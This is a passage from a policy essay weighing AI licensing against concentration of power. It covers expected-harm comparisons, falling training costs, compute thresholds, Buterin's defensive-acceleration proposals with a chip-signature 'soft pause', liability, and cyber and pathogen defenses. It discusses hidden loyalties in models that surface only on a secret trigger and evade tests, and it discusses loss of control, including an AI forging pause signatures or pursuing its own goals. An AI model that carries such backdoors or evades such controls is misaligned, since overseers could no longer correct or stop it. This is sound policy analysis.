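A license could make the race safer without removing anyone from it. If it enforced a safety level of at least 0.9 in the example where μ and e are 1, every team would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would be 0.1 with two teams or with five. Supporters of licensing who worry about racing therefore don't need it to drive developers out, but officials must be able to measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is an assumption of the model.

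The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers overtake each other every few months, and customers can punish a company for an unsafe product. Forethought points out that developers sometimes compete to look more responsible, by publishing safety research or examining each other's models. An American license wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Merging American developers might extend the US lead and give the US time to slow down later, but China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal American model weights.

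### Forbidding hidden loyalties

Licensing could also reduce the danger of a coup directly. A licensing body could forbid hidden loyalties in models and require developers to keep records of who changed a model, what data they used and what instructions they gave it. It could apply the same rules to the versions that executives use inside the company. Approval in advance makes particular sense here because a fine is useless once a hidden loyalty has emerged in a military system.

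Enforcing the ban would be difficult. The Pentagon's memo against Anthropic warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test how each new Claude model answers realistic prompts before the Pentagon uses it. Such tests could easily miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret signal, so inspectors would also need the training records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

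With fewer developers, inspectors would have fewer models to examine and could examine each more thoroughly. But if they missed something, there would be fewer competing experts to find it and fewer other systems to fall back on.

The ban would also work better against a plot by the head of a company than against one by a president who appoints the head of the licensing body. The company head would have to deceive inspectors who don't work for him. The president could tell the licensing body to overlook a model's loyalty to him, or to approve only models that are loyal to him. Buying from several independent suppliers would still offer some protection against him, unless he could give them all the same order.

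## How much safety licensing buys and how to weigh it against concentration

Even if licensing makes coups or political pressure on developers somewhat likelier, it could still be worth having if it prevents enough harm of other kinds. The test is whether it reduces the expected harm from misuse and loss of control by more than it increases the expected harm from concentrated power. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.)

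### A comparison with invented numbers

Let R be the chance that misuse or loss of control ends in catastrophe if nobody needs a license, and f the share of that risk that licensing removes. Let t be the amount by which licensing raises the chance of a lasting tyranny, and h how bad the tyranny would be relative to the catastrophe. Licensing is worthwhile if

fR > th.

Suppose licensing removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe but raises the chance of tyranny by one percentage point, and suppose tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe. The added risk of tyranny is then as bad as 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, so licensing is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 5%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should reject licensing, because it would remove only 0.1 points of risk, while someone who puts it at 10% should accept it, because it would remove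 a full point.

| Chance of catastrophe without a license | Saved if licensing removes 10% of the risk | Saved if it removes 1% | Added by concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Even a single expert's estimates can vary this much. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years a reasonable number and, on another occasion, putting the risk above 50%. But the table also shows that a high estimate of the danger isn't enough to justify a license. If a license removes only 1% of the risk, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 50% before the license is worth having.

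The value of f depends on what governments would do instead. If audits and liability would remove most of the same risk, we should credit licensing only with the rest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doesn't think liability is enough on its own. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting regulation in addition to it.

f could also be negative. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, lists ways in which his own movement could do harm in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). Blocking open-source models could slow research into how models work, and centralizing power over AI could itself set the stage for an AI takeover. If effects like these outweigh the benefits, people who fear AI more should like licensing less.

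### Falling training costs

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that malicious developers can simply not apply for a license. To catch them, officials would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, which works only while a dangerous model takes a lot of computing to train. Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, was trained on 384 chips over 60 days. At the cloud prices they quote, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and they put it below $1 million with bulk discounts. Once training is that cheap, too many people can afford it for anyone to police them, so they expected licensing to help for "at most" a few years.

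Their evidence for the long-run trend, the 44-fold fall in the cost of training image classifiers, works out at about 1.7-fold a year. The costs of language models have fallen much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

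C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, since Meta had trained those models in the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

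At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $17 million in a year and $2.8 million in two, even if chips get no cheaper. But the estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama models they used, Ho and colleagues got results from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year. They got about a ninefold fall when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate of threefold, based on data from 2012 to 2023, with its own range of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

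| Yearly fall in training cost | Cost of a $100 million capability after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers) | $34 million | 8.5 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | $0.4 million | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | $0.03 million | 1.1 years |

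So "at most a few years" has held up well and may even be too long. But the table leaves out experiments and staff, and even a developer that follows others has to spend something on them.

Licensing could also slow the fall in costs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, because researchers need computing power to try out ideas. Under that model, a license that held back the largest projects would also delay better algorithms. However, the model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption hard to rely on.

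There is little sign of a slowdown so far. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of its training. Larger training runs may explain part of the acceleration, so the figure doesn't show how much cheaper training has become.

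### Thresholds that miss frontier models

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A license that relied on SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed those models. Outsiders had typically overestimated the company's compute.

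The disclosure also complicates international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong calls it really bad news for plans that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon fit into clusters that nobody monitors. Another user replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

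To keep covering the same capability, a compute threshold would have to fall as fast as the compute that the capability requires. If 10^26 was right in 2024 and the compute required falls sixfold a year, the equivalent in 2026 is about 3 × 10^24. Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company expects this threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

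David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his remark that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. If Anthropic's figures are right, some leading models use less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks is right that a threshold low enough to cover cheap, dangerous models also covers smaller developers, unless the law exempts them and their models, as Anthropic's proposal does.

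Officials could measure the model instead of the compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes the idea but notes that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game the measure. Both problems suggest that a licensing body would have to test what finished models can do. By then the model exists, and a developer that ignores the law won't submit it for testing.

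### Developers who never apply

Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to train one if a good enough model is available for download. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by two or three months on general measures and by six or seven months at hacking. While the gap stays that size, an American license can delay criminal hackers by about half a year, though training costs alone would suggest two or three years. Loss of control raises a similar problem, because a system nobody can control would endanger Americans wherever it was built.

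In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Such controls help against a competitor that needs more chips, but not against one that copies the result. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made that point in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He thinks AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A license that required strong security could therefore make a delay last longer.

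Howard exaggerated in 2023 when he said that no government could enforce limits on training. He argued that thousands of gamers could pool their graphics chips over the internet, as volunteers had already done for scientific projects, so officials would have to police personal computers. He called global surveillance and the bombing of data centers the only way to get the compliance that licensing requires. But organizers who recruit thousands of gamers would be easy to find, and a license can be useful without stopping everyone. He may still be right that limits on any particular capability can't be enforced in the long run. If the cost of training falls sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train will cost $10,000 in about five years, and officials could then stop people from training one only by watching what they do at home.

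### What a delay is worth

A delay is valuable if somebody uses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software companies need nine months with a new hacking model to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. If criminals get the model on the first day, the public is exposed for nine months. If a license keeps it from criminals for the first six months, the public is exposed for three. Extending the delay past nine months adds no further protection.

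Other defenses take much longer. If it takes five years to build up vaccine factories and screening for dangerous DNA orders, a six-month delay reduces exposure to engineered pathogens from 60 months to 54. The same license would then remove two thirds of the exposure to hacking but only a tenth of the exposure to pathogens. If defenders do nothing during the delay, the license postpones both periods of exposure without shortening either.

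Defenders also need access to the model, so Howard's argument about restricted access applies to safety as well as power. He thinks society protects itself best when security experts and biologists everywhere have full access to the strongest models. Suppose a license kept so many of them out that fixing the software took 18 months instead of nine. Even if the license also delayed criminals by six months, the public would be exposed for 12 months, three more than with no license.

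The case for delay is harder to judge when the danger is losing control of AI, because nobody knows what the equivalent of a software fix would be. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. If that is right, a few extra months would help most when AI can already do much of the safety research and people can still check it. A license that slowed developers earlier could use up political support for delay before delay would be most useful.

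### Howard's dilemma

Howard argues that governments should not license AI whether or not it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If its growth stops at a modest level, society can handle misuse through ordinary liability, so licensing is unnecessary. If AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history, licensing decides who gets full use of it, and those people will rule everyone else.

Many outcomes lie between these two futures. The hacking models of 2026 were dangerous enough for the government to take one off the market, but nobody could have used them to rule the world. Liability is also a weak defense against foreign criminals or terrorists who expect to die. A license that gave people six months to repair software could be useful in such cases without creating a class of rulers.

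Howard also doesn't compare his second future, in which an overwhelmingly powerful technology is licensed, with what would happen without licensing. The same few companies could still build the technology and keep it to themselves, and some of their employees already want to stop releasing the strongest models. Licensing would concentrate power further if it prevented other developers from publishing comparable weights, but that added harm is smaller than the whole gap between rulers and ruled that he describes.

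Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing for nearly the opposite reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. On this view, catastrophe is unlikely, but whoever controls the best models is also unlikely to rule everyone else, and concentration in AI is more like concentration in telecoms or banking. A critic who takes R from Narayanan and Kapoor and t from Howard is combining estimates for two different technologies. Supporters of licensing make the same mistake in reverse if they describe an AI that could end humanity and then treat its owners as ordinary businesses.

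### If nobody controls the AI

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, is among those who fear AI most. In 2026 he told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. On the podcast For Humanity, he said they had less than five years to do so. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

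From this point of view, Howard worries about the wrong thing. If people lose control of a superintelligence, neither a company nor a president gains power, because no human has any, so who owns the model matters only if someone can control it.

In the comparison above, this means multiplying the cost of concentration by the chance that control succeeds. Suppose all the risk in R comes from loss of control. The condition then becomes, approximately,

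fR > (1 − R)th.

If R is 10%, the harm from concentration falls only from 0.5 to 0.45 points. The pessimists' argument makes more difference when the danger is high and the license is weak. With a license that removes 1% of the risk, the break-even value of R falls from 50% to 33%. So the argument can change the conclusion for someone who already thinks loss of control is fairly likely, but it gives an optimist little reason to stop worrying about concentration. It also doesn't apply to misuse, since some people would still be in charge after an engineered pandemic.

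A high estimate of the danger doesn't necessarily favor licensing either. Krueger wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do, above all through the governments of the United States and China, and has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips. On his view, a license that let approved companies keep working toward superintelligence would probably remove very little of the risk. His proposals could remove much more and would solve much of the problem of foreign developers. But they would also give governments control over the hardware that all AI depends on, so both f and t would be larger than under an American license.

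Howard would reply that the number of people with access affects whether AI stays safe. He also argues that developing a model can't do harm, because a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until somebody uses it. That assumption rules out what Krueger and MIRI fear, an AI system that pursues its own goals, perhaps while its developers are still testing it.

### Atom bombs and ballots

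Ngo traces the disagreement to two views of AI risk. Some people see the risk as anarchy, in which small groups can do enormous damage and nobody can stop them, so they want central control. Others see it as concentrated power, in which a few officials or companies can shape everyone's life, so they want openness. Ngo leans toward the second view but thinks both sides have reasonable points, and he fears that AI safety could split along the same lines as American party politics.

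In the discussion under his talk, for example, one commenter said that AI safety advocates had needlessly alienated open-source supporters by failing to appreciate their fear of concentrated power. Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, disagreed. He said the paper had acknowledged Howard's main points, and several of its authors had written about the dangers of centralized AI before. He agreed in hindsight that the paper should have said more about them, but he thought Howard found licensing itself morally outrageous and that softer wording would not have changed this. The commenter replied that centralization was the main question for Howard, so a brief acknowledgment would never have been enough.

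O'Keefe also recalled a July 2023 seminar at which he and a colleague pressed Howard on whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. By O'Keefe's account, Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this belief was reasonable but didn't answer the question, which was what to do if the belief is wrong.

Supporters of licensing should likewise be able to say what they would do if AI turned out to be more like the vote. Anderljung and colleagues partly answered this by proposing licenses only for the riskiest activities, and only if milder rules looked inadequate. It is less clear how anyone would undo a licensing system after finding that the danger had been overestimated. The licensed companies and the officials would both have reasons to keep it, and the licensing of airline routes lasted forty years.

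Ngo suggests reducing t instead of arguing about R. The US Constitution was an attempt to prevent both anarchy and tyranny, and he thinks rules for AI need checks and balances of comparable strength, not just an agency that can veto a release. With the first set of invented numbers, halving the added chance of tyranny would lower the break-even risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2.5%. Some people who now oppose licensing would then have reason to accept it without changing their minds about how dangerous AI is.

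## What decentralists and defensive accelerationists propose instead

Decentralists want to make AI less dangerous without letting a licensing body decide who may build it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has the most detailed program, which he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Other opponents of licensing would build everything faster, prepare society to absorb accidents and attacks, or regulate what people do with models. Most of these proposals assume that defenders can keep up with attackers when both have powerful AI.

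### Afraid of the AI and of its owner

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but wrote that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He worried more about AI than about other technologies because he saw it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He argued that a superintelligent AI would probably need resources and safety whatever its goals, and that people use those resources and might threaten its safety. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average.

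Buterin also fears whoever controls the AI. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot can't watch everyone, but AI could remove that limit. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools could let 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country.

This makes him suspicious of licensing, which he thinks could lead to permanent totalitarian rule even if it reduces the risk of extinction. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would prefer to delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or give one company, government or international body a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers are not typical voters, but the polls made him wonder whether it would be more popular than licensing for governments to ban the most advanced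 research for everyone and require developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

Buterin also doubts that many competing AI developers would keep each other in check for long. It took years of deliberate effort to reduce the share of Ethereum's network run by its leading program, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45%. An AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster than Prysm did. If he is right, rejecting licensing will not by itself keep power dispersed. In the long term, he hopes people will stay in control by merging with AI, starting with devices that connect brains to computers.

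In November 2026, Vitalik Buterin criticized AI companies that see themselves as the responsible ones. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a "Plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their competitors as possible and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is effectively the same as an openly nationalist race, because both plans trust the good guys to build dangerous AI first. He has only medium confidence in this view. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists his alternatives as wider defenses, broader access to open-weight models, and splitting model weights, presumably so that no organization could run a model alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight.

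### Mountains, air filters and fact-checkers

Buterin argues that free societies do best where defense is easy. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to end up under a strong ruler who promises to protect them. Buterin wants technology to make defense easier, as the mountains do for Switzerland.

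Against pandemics, he wants cleaner indoor air, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring for new viruses, and vaccines that any country can make from published instructions. His physical defenses are mostly ways to survive when supply chains fail, because he expects those failures to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Ukraine's use of Starlink satellites to stay online is an example.

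His cyber defenses include safer operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, a voter could prove she is a citizen without revealing who she is. Informational defenses are for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as disputes over misinformation. He likes Community Notes, the system on X that shows a correction to a post only if users from opposing political camps rate the correction helpful.

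Companies have little reason to fund enough of these defenses, because the benefits also go to people who don't pay. Clean air in a train station, for example, protects passengers who contributed nothing. Buterin proposes a fund in which human jurors compare a small sample of projects, two at a time, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. Investors have also shown some interest. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a program that pays founders of defensive startups a stipend for 12 weeks and may then invest $250,000, far less than the billions that go into frontier models.

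In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen credits Buterin with combining ideas that people often think are in tension. AI safety researchers objected that the defenses Buterin proposed might be ready in fifty years, while superintelligence could be six years away. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received and proposed two policies to slow the danger.

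### Liability for users, companies and the owners of hacked machines

Buterin did not want another bill like SB 1047. He rejected the complaint that the bill threatened open source, because its cost threshold exempted nearly all open models. But DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for $6 million, which suggested that such thresholds would soon be out of date. He also expected any government to exempt its own army from safety rules, and he thought armies were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

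His first policy is liability, starting with users because they decide what an AI does. If they have to pay for the damage, they will prefer tools that follow instructions closely to autonomous systems that might do something unexpected. User liability also gives AI companies less reason to spy on their customers or block whole countries. But some users are anonymous, and many couldn't pay for a large accident. He would therefore accept liability for deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service, and for developers. Both have more money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

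Buterin would require companies that keep control of their models to use part of that control for the public's benefit. Developers that had given control away would have less responsibility. This protects open-weight developers, but it could let a company escape responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing its weights. Buterin thinks this problem is manageable because the strongest models will probably stay closed.

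He also suggests suing the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks during a catastrophe. Hospitals and laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure their computers. They might also decide it is safest to move everything to Amazon or Microsoft, much as websites kept Google and dropped smaller vendors when the GDPR took effect. Liability could therefore concentrate power too, though probably less directly than a license.

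Liability works badly when the damage exceeds the defendant's wealth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will spend no more than that to remove a risk whose expected damage is a thousand times as large. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the sum insurers could pay. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability works well for ordinary accidents and for disasters that follow smaller accidents, which serve as warnings.

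### A weekly signature for AI chips

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause" by cutting the world's computing power by about 90–99% for a year or two.

1. Manufacturers put a small security chip into every industrial AI processor, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each hold a secret key. With it they can produce digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the key holder can create.
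3. Each week, all three sign a permission to continue, and the processors run for another week.
4. If an AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that could end in catastrophe, the bodies stop signing and the processors shut down.
5. Inspectors visit random data centers to check that nobody has removed the security chips.

Every processor would accept the same three signatures, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's chips running without keeping everyone else's running too. To prevent the bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favored party, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single organization controls.

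Buterin considers this safer than a shutdown enforced by law alone, because lawmakers can always write in an exception for the military. The same reasoning applies to licenses, since an official can refuse one to a single developer, and its competitors benefit and may be glad to stay quiet. Stopping every industrial chip would hurt all the companies, all their customers and probably the official's own government, so he would struggle to use the switch for a personal grudge or a bribe. The soft pause would not have allowed what the US government did in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market while OpenAI's existing ones stayed on sale.

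Buterin thinks even a one- or two-year pause could be valuable, because a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He admits that both of his policies are stopgaps, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, they would offset a tenfold cut in available compute in about 1.3 years and a hundredfold cut in about 2.6. It would probably take longer in practice, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

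### Who controls the switch

The switch is itself a large central power. The three bodies couldn't favor a company, but any one of them could threaten to stop most of the world's AI unless it got what it wanted. A government that controlled one body would have a veto over every data center on earth. Officials would be tempted to blackmail everyone at once, rather than to play favorites as they are with selective licenses. The switch has the advantage that blackmail is harder to hide than favoritism and would make many more enemies, but the damage could be far greater.

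Requiring all three signatures also raises the risk of an accidental pause. Suppose each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week because of a strike, a cyberattack or a lost key. The chance that at least one signature is missing at some point during a year is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance of an accidental pause would fall to about one in 6,400. But then a single body that saw the danger first could not trigger a pause without a second body's agreement, so a pause might not happen when it was needed.

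A pause would also favor any country that had stockpiled older processors without the security chip, and any army that had secretly built its own. Thieves who copied all three keys could keep the processors running if they could also satisfy the publication check.

The signatures must also remain secure. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, after recent advances in cryptography and hacking, three US government agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand attacks by quantum computers. A processor with an outdated signature scheme built in might accept a forged permission, perhaps one forged by the AI that the pause was supposed to stop.

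The switch also needs the cooperation of every country that makes or buys advanced chips. Buterin prefers this to the American plan of racing ahead and then forcing China to accept limits, because he would rather restrict everyone equally. He has continued to support slowing down, and *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reports that in November he backed slowing the race to build AI data centers.

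### Build faster, absorb the shock, or regulate the use

Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip startup Extropic and posts online as "Beff Jezos", opposes slowing AI development. He is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology in general to advance as quickly as possible. Buterin agrees with much of e/acc and blames regulators for delaying Covid tests and malaria vaccines. But he is uneasy about the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the strongest power will always be one of the good guys.

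Buterin and Jezos debated in a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), released on March 25 and presented again on April 9 as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The host's summary describes e/acc as the view that progress is "the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that careless acceleration could make us lose control. The two disagreed about whether anyone can steer technological progress. If nobody can, then creating a fund for vaccines is as pointless as requiring a license for AI.

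Some history supports Buterin's view. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and it began to recover. Solar panels became cheap after governments and companies paid for decades of research. But in both cases, people could see the damage for years and correct their mistakes. These successes are a poor guide to the danger he fears most, because people might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped control.

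Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend something close to d/acc, although they don't share Buterin's fear of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, the same email could be part of an advertising campaign or a fraud. Better email filters can therefore catch fraud that a safer model wouldn't prevent. Their program also includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI, more technical expertise in government, and several regulators instead of one.

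They concede that parts of this program, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This drawback is minor if they are right about AI, but if Buterin is right, a country that adopted their program without some form of pause could have many powerful systems and no way to stop them.

A more familiar proposal is to regulate risky uses. At the Senate hearing where Altman asked for licenses, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Bank regulators would watch how lenders use AI to judge borrowers, and medical regulators would approve AI that diagnoses patients. These agencies already know their industries, and none of them could decide who may train a frontier model. But such rules work only on users who can be found and have something to lose. They can make a hospital more careful but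 are unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal, and they don't address a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

### Defenders have to fix what they find

Widespread AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Defenders find and fix each one with probability d, and attackers find each one with probability a. If these chances are independent, the probability that attackers find at least one flaw that is still open is

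1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^10.

With d at 80% and a at 50%, attackers succeed 65% of the time. If better AI raises d to 98% and a to 90%, attackers succeed only 17% of the time, despite having much better tools, because so few flaws are left. This is the best case for the decentralists, but it requires defenders to fix the flaws they find. If defenders find 98% of the flaws but fix only half of those, attackers succeed more than 99% of the time.

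Defenders are now struggling to fix the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix. Many of the rest may be recent, minor or already repaired without an update to the ledger, and the figure will presumably rise. Still, maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't repair software as fast as AI finds flaws in it.

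Hurried fixes also cause damage. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #195* that cyber incidents rose again in mid-November. The affected organizations mostly denied being attacked, and some blamed crashes on having to install fixes quickly.

The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, went better. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that on October 21 the language's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass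 attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large-scale attacks.

This is encouraging for decentralists, since researchers using commercial models got there before criminals did. But the sample is small and five days is a short time. The defense also relied on some centralization, because one group of maintainers could issue a fix for most of the web. Nor does the episode show what happens when everyone has the strongest models, since Project Glasswing gave its members early access to Mythos Preview and open-weight models still trail at hacking. Mowshowitz thinks AI's next discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. On that view, defenders have kept up partly because access was restricted.

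In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that society doesn't need an advantage over attackers in every field, because strong defenses in one can make up for weak ones in another. That is plausible for related threats. For example, better computer security makes it harder to steal a dangerous genetic sequence. But it won't protect people from a biological virus that someone has already released.

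### What protects people from an engineered pathogen?

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect millions of human bodies that quickly. *Random Developer's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that security researchers publish flaws on the assumption that somebody can fix them. Many weaknesses in the physical world have no fix, or only an expensive partial one, so giving everyone a model that can find them helps attackers immediately and defenders much later, if at all.

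Liability also fails here, because a court can't punish someone it can't identify. Buterin notes that a person can order a genetic sequence from a laboratory and receive it within five days, and that nobody may ever learn who released a virus.

Today's defenses are slow or incomplete. Buterin wants people everywhere to have a vaccine or a similar treatment within a month of an outbreak. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Britain and the United States did not authorize the first vaccines until December. Filters, germ-killing lamps and masks are the most promising part of his plan because they can work even when no one knows what the pathogen is, but most buildings don't have good filters or these lamps.

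Whether these defenses would be enough depends on how contagious the pathogen is. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks only when defenses cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R. Suppose cleaner air halves transmission, and testing and staying home when infected remove 60% of what remains. Together they cut transmission by 80%, which lowers an R of 3 to 0.6 and ends the outbreak, but lowers an R of 10 only to 2, so the virus keeps spreading. Buterin describes a fictional pandemic in 2042 that ends because 60% of people wear masks and stay home when their devices tell them to, in buildings with heavily filtered air. Those measures would work against a moderately contagious virus, but an attacker with a capable AI could try to make a more contagious one.

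Governments could also require every company that makes synthetic DNA to screen its orders for dangerous sequences, as many already do voluntarily. This would be a central checkpoint, but it would control a physical product and give officials no say over who may build or publish an AI model. The requirement would have to cover nearly every supplier in the world, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

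## Safeguards proposed to keep a licensing body accountable

Many people who want a licensing body because they fear AI also fear that its officials would abuse their power. Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB*, supported most of the main ideas in a detailed licensing bill, but he was uncomfortable that officials could consider an applicant's reputation, which he thought "could absolutely be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit". Several groups have proposed safeguards against such abuse. The federal agencies that license drugs and nuclear reactors have used many of these safeguards for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

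### Plans from people who expect disaster

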